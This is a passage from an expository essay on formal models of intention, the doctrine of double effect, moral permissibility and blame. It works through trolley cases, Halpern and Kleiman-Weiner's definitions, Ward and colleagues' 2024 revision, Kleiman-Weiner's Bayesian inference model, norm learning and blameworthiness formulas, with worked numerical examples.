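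The definition first asks which variables the agent acted to affect. Let a be the action and O a set of outcome variables. The observer holds O at the values that a would give it, and lets the agent do something else. If some alternative a′ is now at least as good as a, then affecting O was the point of doing a:

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O held at the values a would give it)

As before, O must be minimal. The agent intends to affect any variable that belongs to at least one minimal set, which allows for people who act for more than one reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Louis gains 50 units of utility from each death and would lose 200 by going to jail. If the chance of jail is 10 percent, planting the bomb has an expected utility of 80. If Rufus were certain to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis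 would get 50 without the bomb, so he would still plant it to kill Sibella, and the same holds with the victims swapped. Under a test that considered each victim separately, neither death would count as intended. But if both deaths were certain without the bomb, he would get 100 by staying at home, so he would not plant it. The two deaths therefore form a minimal set, and Louis intends both. If he had wanted only Rufus dead, Rufus's death would form a minimal set by itself, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

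The formula takes its maximum over a reference set, the alternatives that the observer compares with the act. The choice of set can change which outcomes count as intended. In another example, an agent can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He values each life at 10, the shoes at 10.5 and the trouble of a rescue at −1. Saving George is therefore worth 9 to him and saving the other two 8.5, so he saves George. If the observer compares this only with doing nothing, the agent intends only to save George. But if the reference set includes the rescue of Tom and Jim, he also intends to keep his shoes clean, because he would have saved the two men if the shoes had been safe either way.

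Most people would probably want the observer to notice the shoes, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set can include whatever society regards as the moral choice. But then the observer needs a moral view about what the agent should have considered in order to work out what the agent intended, whereas under the doctrine of double effect the observer is meant to infer the intention first and use it to reach a moral verdict.

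The second step distinguishes the outcomes an agent intends from the variables she intends to affect. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a patient's lung because it is the only hope of curing a cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. So the definition adds that an agent intends a particular value of a variable only if she thinks that value is possible and it has the highest expected utility of the possible values. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "intends" sounds odd when the chances are poor, as when someone buys a lottery ticket hoping to win five million dollars.

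### The 2024 revision

The central idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) is that an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing the same outcome from another action would make that other action just as good for the agent.

In the first example, a man named Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were guaranteed the money without a fire, he would have no reason to start one, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were guaranteed to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

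In the second example, from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a nephew is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The thought of it upsets him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but few people would say he killed him intentionally. Ward and colleagues explain this by drawing the diagram from the nephew's point of view, where the pedestrian and the uncle are two different people. In that diagram, hitting the pedestrian does nothing to kill the uncle, and the nephew has no wish to hit a pedestrian. An observer who drew the diagram from the facts alone would wrongly conclude that he intended the death.

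The third example is a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. No single benefit would persuade her to give, and she also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 5, so that giving is worth 7. If one benefit were guaranteed without a gift, keeping the money would be worth 4, and she would still give. If two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 8, and she would not give. Any two benefits therefore form a minimal set, so she intends each of the three. The mailing list is in none of these sets, because removing it from a set never changes whether she would give. The definition has a slightly odd result with these numbers. The set of all three benefits is not minimal, so she intends each one but, strictly speaking, not all three at once.

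So far the 2018 definition would give much the same answers. Ward and colleagues fault its second step, which picks out the best possible value of a variable without checking whether the agent can bring that value about. Their example is a video service that chooses what to show in order to maximise viewing time. Sometimes a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which the service can't influence. Say an awake viewer watches for one hour, and the app runs for eight hours when a viewer falls asleep. The service affects viewing time, which satisfies the first step. The best possible value is eight hours, so under the 2018 definition the service intends eight hours of viewing, which it can get only by luck. Under the same definition it doesn't intend the single hour, even though it chose the video to get that hour.

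Ward and colleagues replace the search for a best value with a search for the smallest set of circumstances in which the outcome would have to be guaranteed for another action to be just as good as the agent's. When the viewer is asleep, the app runs no matter what the service does, so a guarantee adds nothing and that circumstance is never in the set. When the viewer is awake, the guarantee matters, and the service intends the viewing. The same change resolves the surgeon case, because the operation makes a difference only in the circumstances where it cures the patient.

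Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then in the agent's own model of the world the decision was an actual cause of that outcome. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause something it believes would happen regardless of what it did. They also give a version of their definition of intention that an observer can apply to behaviour without knowing the agent's utilities, and they test it on AI systems.

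### Removing an outcome or guaranteeing it

The test in the 2015 paper removes an outcome from the diagram, while the two later definitions guarantee it. Kleiman-Weiner's thesis restates the 2015 definition and allows nodes to be either "removed or fixed". Removing and guaranteeing an outcome give the same answer for the insurance fire, but an objection from the philosopher Frances Kamm shows that they can give different answers.

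Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, sets out Kamm's argument that acting because of an effect is not always acting in order to produce it. Many people assume that if someone would decline to do an act because it would not have a certain effect, they intend that effect. Kamm's counterexample is a host who gives a party because she believes it will make her guests feel indebted to her. She wouldn't give the party otherwise, but she doesn't give it in order to make them feel indebted.

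Suppose the fun of the party is worth 3 to the host and cleaning up the mess is worth −4, but guests who feel indebted will stay and clean up for her. The party is then worth 3 with indebted guests and −1 without them. If the observer removes the feeling of indebtedness, the host cancels the party, so under the 2015 definition she intends her guests to feel indebted. Now suppose her guests will feel indebted whether or not she gives the party. She still gives it for the fun, so under the two later definitions the feeling is a side effect, which agrees with Kamm.

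Kamm concludes that the assumption she rejects cannot show that the agent in the loop case intends to hit the man, but the 2018 and 2024 definitions seem to imply that the agent does. If the hit were guaranteed without the switch, then under the equation TS = TH the trolley would stop, and the agent would not need to throw the switch. But that equation treats the trolley as a single threat, and a defender of Kamm could model the case differently. At first the trolley threatens the five from the front. Throwing the switch removes that threat but creates a second one, because the trolley will come round the loop and reach them from behind. Hitting the man removes only the second threat, much as the guests' help removes only the mess. If the hit were guaranteed without the switch, the trolley would still kill the five from the front, so the agent would still throw the switch and the hit would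 be a side effect.

| Outcome | Removing it (2015) | Guaranteeing it (2018 and 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Side track: the man's death | Side effect | Side effect |
| Loop with one threat: the hit | Intended | Intended |
| Loop with two threats: the hit | Intended | Side effect |
| Party: the guests' sense of debt | Intended | Side effect |

Both drawings show the same physical events on the loop, so anyone using the loop as evidence for the doctrine of double effect has to argue for the one-threat drawing, or for removal as the right test. The party case counts against removal. The argument for the one-threat drawing is that a single trolley is heading for the same five people throughout, and it is hard to see why its direction should matter so much.

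### Hitting a man without intending to harm him

As the loop is usually drawn, all three definitions imply that the agent can intend the hit without intending the death. Many people will find this too convenient. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp open *Quinn on Double Effect* with a line from the Talmud to the effect that a man who cuts off a chicken's head can't disclaim responsibility for its death. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to what an agent intends that calling them side effects seems absurd, and defenders of double effect need a principled way to identify them.

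The separation also applies well beyond the loop case. Thomson's surgeon, who cuts up a healthy visitor to save five patients, needs the visitor's organs but doesn't need him to die. The plan would still work if the visitor could survive without them. If the diagram has one node for taking the organs and another for the death, the death is a side effect under all three definitions. The same reasoning applies to the first bomber pilot, who only needs the enemy to believe that the civilians are dead. A doctrine that forbids intending death would then not forbid any of these acts, even though it is meant to forbid acts of this kind.

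One solution is to use a model with fewer nodes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if a single variable covers both the hit and the death, so that TS = D, the agent in the loop case does intend the man's death. The other two definitions give the same result for this model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the model is appropriate when the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. They accept that intention depends on the model, and a defender can reasonably say that it should, because intentions depend on how agents see their own actions.

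But this makes the verdict depend on the agent's imagination. A killer who can picture a miraculous survival would intend less than one who can't, and that seems a poor reason to judge him less harshly. The observer also can't merge two events whenever the first is certain to lead to the second. On the side track, the man's death is just as certain once the trolley turns. If the turn and the death were one node, the agent would intend the death there too, and the contrast with the loop would disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same dilemma in a traditional application of double effect, which permits removing a pregnant woman's cancerous womb but forbids an abortion to save her life. Critics argue that the fetus's death is either a side effect in both operations or part of the means in both. The encyclopedia reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

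Defenders of the 2015 definition can reply more modestly that being hit by a trolley is already a harm, even if the agent doesn't intend the death. The death follows from the collision, but the crushing of the man's body is hardly a separate event from it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues need something like this reply because they suggest that an intention to harm explains why people approve less of acting in the loop case, but their diagram contains only an intention to hit the man. The reply works well for trolleys and scalpels, but less well for the pilot, who can say that he intends only an explosion and a city that looks ruined.

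Ward and colleagues can reply that they never meant their definition to cover everything a person might be held responsible for. It covers what lawyers call direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome, either as an end or as a means. Indirect intent also includes the almost certain side effects of what the agent directly intends. Someone who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on it may have no interest in killing the passengers, but indirectly intends their deaths. Including indirect intent prevents the bomber from escaping blame by saying he didn't want the deaths, and it resolves the surgeon case too. But it can't distinguish the loop case from the side-track case, because the man on the side track is also almost certain to die.

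The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed changing the doctrine while keeping the strict notion of intention. He distinguishes direct from indirect agency. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they are harmed as a result. The harm itself need not be useful or intended. An observer can apply this rule with any of the three definitions by finding the intended nodes, checking whether any of them involves the victim, and then checking whether arrows lead from there to the harm. The surgeon and the first pilot fail this test however finely the modeller divides the events. The agent on the loop also fails, at least if the trolley counts as one threat. The agent on the side track passes, because the man's involvement does not serve the agent's purpose.

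Quinn's rule also has problems. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades deliberately involves himself in something that kills him, so the rule counts his death as a direct harm, whereas defenders of double effect had always treated it as a side effect. The encyclopedia raises the same difficulty for killing in self-defence with overwhelming force. If these acts are permissible, the reason can't be that the harm is indirect. Quinn's rule can still allow them, because it requires only that direct agency have a greater benefit to justify it than indirect agency does. This also fits the surveys better than an absolute ban would, since most people accept throwing the switch on the loop, though fewer than accept it on the side track.

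## From inferred intention to a verdict of permissibility

Quinn's rule, like the doctrine it revises, applies when the observer already knows the agent's intention. But an observer who sees someone throw a switch has to judge the act while still unsure what the agent was trying to do. The rest of the 2015 model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues handles this uncertainty. It estimates the probability that the agent intended harm and uses that probability to predict how likely people are to call the act permissible.

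### The brother on the track

In one scenario, Hank sees a trolley heading for one stranger and diverts it towards two. Participants judged this highly impermissible and inferred that he meant to kill the two. When the one man was Hank's brother, they judged the same act permissible and took him to be following a norm, or shared rule, that people should put loved ones first. If Hank instead saves two strangers and kills his brother, he may believe that all lives count equally, or he may have wanted his brother dead.

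The observer therefore has to infer Hank's intention (I), desires (D) and norms (N) together from his action (A):

P(I, D, N | A) = P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I) / P(A)

P(D, N) is the observer's prior over what Hank might want and which norm he might follow. Given particular desires and a norm, Hank's influence diagram has a best policy. The removal test identifies what Hank intended that policy to achieve, which gives P(I | D, N). P(A | I) depends on whether the plan includes the action the observer saw.

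In the prior, the value to Hank of sparing the people on a track is their number multiplied by random noise, and it is negative if he wants them dead. There is a 10 percent chance that he wants to kill as many people as possible. If he doesn't, there is a separate 5 percent chance for each track that he wants the people on it dead. There is a 55 percent chance that he puts loved ones first, in which case his brother counts as 30 strangers.

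P(A) is hard to calculate directly, so the program uses rejection sampling. It draws Hank's desires and norm from the prior and works out what he would do. If this matches what the observer saw, the program keeps the sample, and if not, it discards it. After many draws, the proportion of kept samples in which Hank intended to kill estimates the probability of intended harm.

Without the noise, this comes down to counting. Out of 10,000 Hanks, about 8,120 wish everyone well, 1,020 want everyone dead, 430 want only the people on the main track dead and 430 only those on the side track. Suppose the brother is on the main track, two strangers are on the side track, and Hank throws the switch. Three kinds of Hank would do this:

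- 4,470 who wish everyone well and put loved ones first
- 430 who want only the two strangers dead
- 460 who want everyone dead and count all lives equally, so prefer two deaths to one

The program discards the rest. Of the 5,360 that remain, 890 wanted the strangers dead, or 17 percent. The same count for other layouts gives:

| Main track | Side track | Chance that Hank meant to kill those on the side track | Chance that he puts loved ones first |
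|---|---|---|---|
| Two strangers | One stranger | 5% | 55% |
| One stranger | Two strangers | 100% | 55% |
| His brother | Two strangers | 17% | 88% |
| Two strangers | His brother | 21% | 17% |

In the full model, noise can make a well-meaning Hank misjudge the situation, so the 100 percent figure would be lower. The last row includes the odd case of a murderous Hank who "puts loved ones first." He especially wants to kill his brother, because the model multiplies the brother's value by 30 whether Hank wants him alive or dead.

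### Turning the probability into a verdict

The 2015 model then calculates permissibility as a weighted sum:

permissibility = 0.8 × intention term + 0.2 × lives term

intention term = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (1 − p − 0.7)))

lives term = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × L))

Here p is the probability that the agent intended harm, and L is the number of lives saved minus the number lost. Both terms lie between 0 and 1. The intention term falls to one half when p reaches 0.3, so a fairly modest suspicion counts against the agent.

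If p is 0.10 and four lives are saved on balance, the intention term is 0.80 and the lives term 0.77, and permissibility is about 0.80. If p is 0.60 and four lives are lost on balance, the terms are 0.11 and 0.23, and permissibility is about 0.13. Swapping the inputs shows how much each one matters:

| Probability of intended harm | Four lives saved on balance | Four lives lost on balance |
|---|---|---|
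| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The change in intention moves the verdict by 0.55, and the change in lives moves it by only 0.11. Because the lives term has a weight of 0.2, it can never move the verdict by more than that. If the observer is 90 percent sure that an agent meant no harm, the formula gives at least 0.64, no matter how many people die.

The doctrine of double effect is stricter. Kleiman-Weiner gives a version from the legal scholar John Mikhail, in which an act that does both good and harm is permissible if it meets four conditions:

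1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends the good outcomes and not the bad ones.
3. There is no way to produce the good outcomes without the bad ones.
4. The bad outcomes are not out of proportion to the good.

An act has to meet all four conditions, so a good intention can't make up for a disproportionate number of deaths the way it can in a weighted sum.

Kleiman-Weiner's thesis replaces the sum with a formula closer to the doctrine. After some algebra it comes to

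permissibility = (1 − p) × q × 1 / (1 + g)

where q is the probability that the agent intended to help someone, and g is how far the result falls short of the best the agent could have achieved. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a very low value for any one of them makes the act impermissible. A well-meaning agent whose choice falls 999 lives short of the best one now gets about 0.001. The last factor applies only to actions that cause harm, not to failures to act.

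The formula can measure g by the agent's own values if society accepts the norm behind them. In this version, a brother counts as ten strangers. If Hank kills five strangers to save his brother, g is 0 by his own values and the last factor is 1. If the observer counts all lives equally, g is 4 and the factor is 0.2. The observer therefore has to know which norm Hank followed and whether society accepts it.

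### How closely the model matches people

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the 2015 version on 100 people recruited online. Each track held either Hank's brother or one, two or five strangers, and at least one track held a single person, which allows 11 layouts. In every story the researchers analysed, Hank threw the switch. Participants said whether this was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to show whether they thought he valued all lives equally or only loved ones.

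Participants found the act more permissible the more people it saved and the fewer it killed. They found it less permissible to kill the brother than a stranger for the same number of lives saved. In every layout, they were more willing to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill, although the act did both. The model reproduces this because its prior assigns a low probability to a wish to kill. Its predictions correlated with participants' average answers at 0.97, and a version with three fitted parameters instead of five reached 0.95.

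The 0.97 measures the overall fit, which includes the questions about intentions and norms as well as permissibility. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report no test on data held back from fitting the parameters, and all their quantitative data come from side-track layouts. The experiment also can't show that the inferred intention produced the verdict, because a participant who already thought the act was wrong might have been more willing to say that Hank meant to kill.

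The thesis fills some of these gaps. It repeats the study with 202 people and adds stories in which Hank leaves the switch alone, which participants always found more permissible than throwing it. In another study, with 245 people, Hank owns the train company, and in some stories equipment worth over 20 million dollars is on one of the tracks. When the equipment and one person were on the main track and Hank diverted the trolley towards five people, participants inferred that he did it to save the equipment, and that he wanted neither to save the one person nor to kill the five. The equipment had only a subtle effect on how permissible participants found his actions.

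Kleiman-Weiner also fitted the revised model to half of the data from these two studies and the side-side track study, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 100 times. The model's predictions correlated with the held-out answers at 0.94. Another model, which weighted the features of each story, reached only 0.71, even though it had 96 parameters and the revised model had four. This is good evidence against overfitting, but both halves came from the same few layouts, so it doesn't show that the model would work on a new one.

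The loop is an obvious test, but neither version has quantitative data on it. If the intended hit counts as intended harm, p is 1 and the 2015 formula gives 0.16 for saving five people when one dies. If only an intended death counts, p is about 0.05 (leaving out the noise) and the formula gives 0.84, the same as for the side track. When the man's body stops the trolley, 56 percent of people accepted throwing the switch in the survey by Hauser and colleagues, and 72 percent did in the survey by Awad and colleagues. To match those figures, p would have to be about 0.30 for the first survey and 0.17 for the second, as if people gave a collision only partial weight as an intended harm. If the hit counts, the revised formula fits worse than the 2015 one, because it gives zero.

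### Where the observer's norms come from

In 2015 the modellers themselves set how much a brother is worth and how many people put loved ones first. A human observer has to learn both, and *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes how someone could do so by watching other people's choices.

In their model, an agent i gets utility from its own welfare and from the welfare of others:

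U(i) = (1 − γ) × own welfare + Σ γ × α(i, j) × welfare of j

Here γ is how much the agent cares about other people in general, and α(i, j) is how much it cares about person j. An observer could never learn a separate α for every pair of people, so the model builds each one from a few principles:

α(i, j) = φ(i, j) + Σ w(p) × f(p, i, j)

The function f is 1 if a relationship p holds between the two people and 0 if it doesn't. The weight the agent gives to that relationship is w(p). The relationships are being family, belonging to the same group, having exchanged favours, belonging to a wider circle of cooperative people, and being a person. The weight on oneself sets γ, and φ includes any personal feeling that these principles don't cover.

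Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.38 to family, 0.20 to his group and 0.02 to everyone, and adds the weights that apply to each person. If no other relationship applies, he values his brother at 0.60 and an outsider at 0.02, so his brother is worth 30 outsiders. But he values a stranger from his own group at 0.22, so his brother is worth fewer than three of them. Using a single fixed number for how many strangers a brother is worth therefore means assuming whether those strangers belong to the agent's group.

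The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer weights from choices, and assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights. This assumption lets it form expectations about people it has hardly seen. In a simulated society of 20 agents, a learner that mostly watched two relatives soon worked out the values of its family and group, but remained very unsure about outsiders.

Knowing other people's values doesn't settle which values to adopt. In the model, learners move their own weights towards those of people they care about and try to make their principles fit their feelings. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate the second process with Huckleberry Finn, who grows fond of Jim, a runaway slave, even though he was raised on principles that give Jim little worth. Giving more weight to everyone removes the conflict between his feelings and his principles.

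The simulated society moved from favouring family and group to mostly impartial values within three generations when a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random. The change took about ten generations when people formed attachments mainly with those they already met, and it hardly happened when learners made no effort to reconcile their principles with their feelings.

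These simulations show what such learners would do, not what children do. The model covers only how much each person's welfare counts, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave a rule against intending harm for later work. An observer who learned morality this way might know how much weight to give a brother's welfare and still judge the loop and side-track cases alike.

An observer needs a different kind of inference to learn rules of conduct, because one person's behaviour may reflect only that person's tastes. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) treats a norm as a hidden cause that acts on everyone in the same situation. In its example, a visitor to a foreign cafeteria sees Bailey leave a tray on the table, which suggests that no rule requires people to return trays. Casey then asks Bailey to take the tray back, which suggests that there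 is such a rule.

Suppose the visitor starts with a probability of 0.70 that the rule exists (all numbers here are invented). People leave their trays 20 percent of the time if there is a rule and 60 percent if there isn't. Seeing Bailey leave the tray lowers the probability to 0.44. If onlookers complain 40 percent of the time when there is a rule and 5 percent when there isn't, Casey's complaint raises it to 0.86. The visitor is now more confident that the rule exists than at the start, even though Bailey left the tray, because Casey objected.

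Tan and Ong tested this with 200 American participants, using the tray story and another about dropping paper in the street. Some participants judged how likely people were to act in certain ways given certain norms and desires. The researchers put these judgments into several models and compared the results with what other participants inferred from the actions. In both stories, belief in the norm fell after a violation and rose again after a complaint. The correlations were:

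| What causes people's actions in the model | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and desires, with norms also shaping desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires, independently | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desires only, but norms shape desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only, no norms | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the first model, partly because participants said directly that norms affect both what people want and what they do. The littering results support this model, but the tray results don't, since a model with no norms did equally well. Before seeing anyone act, many participants were already sure that the norms existed, so the study provides less evidence about how people learn an unfamiliar rule.

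Both studies explain how an observer could learn which rules a society follows. If the observer sees people condemn agents who intend harm and excuse those who merely foresee it, the observer can learn something like the doctrine of double effect. Whether people are right to judge this way is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about it.

### Does intention bear on permissibility at all?

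Defenders of double effect hold that an agent's intention can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Thomson and T. M. Scanlon hold that it generally can't, though an intention to harm does reveal something bad about the agent or the agent's reasoning.

The defenders can point to the two bomber pilots, whose raids kill the same number of civilians. One explanation of the difference, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that someone who aims at harm has to be guided by it. If the civilians move to a shelter, the pilot who needs them dead has a reason to bomb the shelter, while the pilot attacking a factory has no such reason and would be glad to find the streets empty. On this view, the first pilot's whole plan is directed against the people he kills, and they have a complaint against him that the factory's neighbours don't have against the second.

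Scanlon can reply that this difference concerns what the pilots would do if the civilians moved. Chasing them to the shelter would be a further act, which an observer can condemn if it happens. Scanlon also explains the original pair of raids without appealing to intention. A military gain such as destroying a factory can sometimes justify the deaths of civilians nearby, but frightening the population can't, so the first raid has no adequate justification, whatever the pilot has in mind.

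A case in which both pilots fly the same raid separates the two accounts. They bomb the same factory and kill the same civilians, but the first intends to destroy the factory and the second intends to kill the civilians. Double effect permits only the first pilot to release his bombs. For Scanlon, both may, though the second does so for a terrible reason. Scanlon's answer seems more plausible here than in the original pair of cases, where the targets differed as well as the intentions.

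Thomson's best argument is about advice. In an article on self-defence, she imagines a pilot asking whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. Telling him that it depends on his intention would be very odd. He wants to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and examining his own motives wouldn't help. Similarly, if a bystander at the switch hates the man on the side track, it is hard to believe that he must therefore let five other people die.

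Defenders can answer that advice is about plans as well as movements. They can tell the pilot he may bomb the place to destroy the factory but not to kill the children. They can also distinguish desire from intention. The bystander may throw the switch to save the five even if he will be pleased when the man dies, because being pleased about an outcome isn't the same as acting to bring it about.

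This is a reasonable reply, but the 2015 model can't use it, because in that model an agent's beliefs and utilities fix what the agent intends. Suppose the bystander hates the man enough to throw the switch just to kill him, and would also throw it just to save the five. His choice changes only if the observer removes both outcomes. The two therefore form a minimal set, so he intends the death. In the model, he can't choose to act only for the five while he still hates the man that much. For the reply to work, a program would need to model how agents choose which of their reasons to act on.

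Scanlon also has an explanation of why so many people think intention matters. We use the same moral principles to decide what to do and to assess how someone else decided, so when asked whether Hank's act was permissible, it is easy to criticise his reasoning instead. Kleiman-Weiner cites Scanlon's case of someone who saves the life of a political opponent's mother so that the opponent won't inherit her money and spend it on the campaign. The rescue is plainly permissible despite the shabby motive.

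Defenders can object that the explanation doesn't fit the loop case very well. Survey participants learn nothing worse about the person at the switch in that case than in the side-track case. In both cases that person seems to be trying to save five people, yet fewer participants accept the act in the loop case. Scanlon could answer that participants are responding to the man's role in the rescue, which they can infer from the layout of the track without considering anyone's mind. Comparing the two cases can't settle which explanation is right, because both the man's role and the agent's intention change between them.

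A better experiment would keep the track the same and vary only the agent's reasons. Some participants would advise the agent beforehand, and others would judge the act afterwards. If Scanlon is right, a bad intention should lower permissibility ratings much more in the second group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked only for judgments after the act. Even a clear result would show only how people use the word "permissible", and a philosopher could still say that they use it wrongly.

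### What a program would compute

A program based on double effect would use the inferred intention as an input to permissibility. A program based on Thomson's or Scanlon's view would calculate permissibility from the available options, their effects and the rights of the people involved, and use the intention to assess the agent, including for blame, which is a separate verdict. Here are the results for four cases in which five people live and one dies, using the 2015 formula for the first program and Thomson's opinions for the second:

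| Case | With intention in the verdict | With intention left out |
|---|---|---|
| Side track, bystander known to wish nobody harm | 0.87 | Permissible |
| Side track, bystander known to want the man dead | 0.16 | Permissible, but the bystander is dangerous |
| Loop, if the hit counts as intended harm | 0.16 | Permissible |
| Surgeon who cuts up a visitor for his organs, if the cutting counts as intended harm | 0.16 | Impermissible |

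The formula gives the last three cases the same score because it uses only the intention to harm and the number of lives. Few people would judge the bystander on the loop and the surgeon the same way, and Thomson doesn't. She thinks the surgeon would violate a right that the visitor has. A program based on her view would need a list of such rights, and nobody has fitted such a program to data like these. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared their full model with one based only on lives, they weren't testing Thomson's position, since counting lives would allow the surgeon to operate.

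The revised formula would give a different verdict from Thomson's and Scanlon's in another case. Suppose the owner of the train company throws the switch only to save his equipment. Throwing it also saves five people but kills one. Saving the five is no part of his plan, so q is 0 and permissibility is 0. Yet a decent person would have done the same thing, and it would be strange to warn the owner not to throw the switch when five lives depend on it. This problem doesn't arise for Scanlon's rescuer, who needs the mother to live and so intends to save her as a means.

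Even a program that left intention out of its verdict would sometimes have to infer it. On the side-side track, the number of deaths depends on whether the agent will throw the second switch. Scanlon accepts that intentions matter as evidence of what an agent will do next. Both programs would therefore estimate the chance that the agent means to finish the plan, but this one would use the estimate only to predict how many people will die.

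## Blame, and how outcomes and norms change the reading of a mind

Much of what Thomson and Scanlon call assessing the agent concerns blame. Cushman's welding stories showed that the harm done affects judgments of blame far more than judgments of wrongness, so an observer predicting blame has to track both what the agent caused and what the agent was thinking. The two are hard to separate because people also treat a bad outcome or a broken rule as a clue to the agent's thinking.

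### Mind and cause

Cushman found that intending harm and causing it have roughly additive effects on blame, whereas one tradition in psychology held that blame requires both. People still blame Jenny if she tries to burn her partner and fails, and they blame her a little if she burns the partner by accident. Judgments of blame and wrongness differed most when the attempt failed because the partner happened to let go in time. Compared with a successful attempt, blame fell by more than wrongness did.

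Cushman then asked new participants different questions about the same stories. Judgments of permissibility, like those of wrongness, depended mainly on the agent's mental state, while judgments of punishment, like those of blame, also depended on the outcome.

Suppose Jenny tries to burn her partner's hand and fails. In one ending nobody gets hurt, and in another the partner burns the same hand on a stove that has nothing to do with Jenny. In cases with this structure, people surprisingly blamed and punished the would-be attacker less when the harm happened anyway. Cushman explains this as a competition between two processes. In one, people start from the harm and look for its cause, and in the other, they start from the action and consider the mental state behind it. When the partner is burned, the first process leads people to the stove, and they partly overlook Jenny. When nobody is burned,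 they have only her attempt to judge.

Guglielmo objects that Cushman's model treats whether a harm occurred and whether the agent caused it as one input. People blame an agent more when the agent causes a harm than when someone else causes the same harm, so the agent's causal role seems to matter more than the occurrence of the harm.

### A formula for blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. It measures how much the act raised the chance of a bad outcome, with a discount if the alternative was costly. For an act a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ:

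δ = max(0, P(φ | a) − P(φ | a′))

blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the cost of an act to the agent, such as effort, danger or distress. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and when it is very large, cost hardly excuses the agent at all. The observer calculates the figure for every alternative and keeps the highest.

Suppose that welding at once gives a 90 percent chance of a burn, and fetching a clamp first gives 10 percent. Then δ is 0.8, and the result depends on how much trouble the clamp is:

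| Extra cost of fetching the clamp | Blameworthiness if N = 10 | Blameworthiness if N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.73 |

The discount is meant for cases like Bob's, where he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. His inaction raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him.

The formula scores each outcome separately, so an agent who passes up a better act isn't necessarily blameworthy for everything that goes wrong. In another example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five will still die, and the sixth will die with a probability of 0.2. If he doesn't pull it, his blameworthiness is 0 for the five deaths and, provided that pulling it has no drawback, 0.8 for the sixth.

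An observer also has to decide whose probabilities to use. A man who drives after several beers may think an accident unlikely. A doctor may think a drug safe because he never read the warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities these people should have had. That seems right for the doctor, but the formula then no longer measures what the agent believed. If Jenny should have known about the heat, she gets the same score whether she knew or not, even though the agent's belief was the largest influence on blame in Cushman's data.

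The formula deliberately leaves out two other influences, what the agent wanted and what actually happened, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention and actual causation as separate ingredients of moral responsibility. A bystander who throws the switch in the side-track case is therefore fully blameworthy for the one death, whether or not he wanted it (if throwing the switch is no more costly than doing nothing). Hal and Peter, the two drunk drivers, took the same risk and get the same score for endangering a child, though only Peter killed one. The score therefore does not predict how much people will blame someone.

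Blame is also hard to assign in groups. If every fisherman in a village expects the others to overfish, none can expect to save the stock by holding back, so each has a blameworthiness near 0 for the collapse. But the village, treated as a single agent, has a blameworthiness near 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the village's blameworthiness among the fishermen.

### Blame without words

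In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) showed people animations instead of written stories. Each animation has an agent, a patient (the figure who may get hurt) and a fireball. The agent can see the fireball and touch it safely, but the patient can't see it and burns on contact. Earlier researchers had proposed that people judge such scenes directly from visual features, such as how far the agent travels or whether it touches the patient. Sosa and colleagues think those features matter because of what they reveal about the agent's mind.

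An earlier draft of *Moral Dynamics* sets out the reasoning. The agent's utility is the reward from how things turn out minus the cost of acting:

U(s, a) = R(s) − C(a)

A rational agent exerts effort only for a reward that outweighs it. So if the agent pushes the patient a long way into the fire, the observer can conclude that it badly wanted the patient to burn. The model estimates the desire to harm by adding up the physical force the agent applies over the scene. It counts only effort spent on the harm, so an agent that first runs around in circles isn't judged worse for it.

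This is an approximation, because effort sets only a lower limit on desire. A killer who needs only to nudge his victim off a cliff makes little effort, so this measure could greatly underestimate how much he wants the victim dead.

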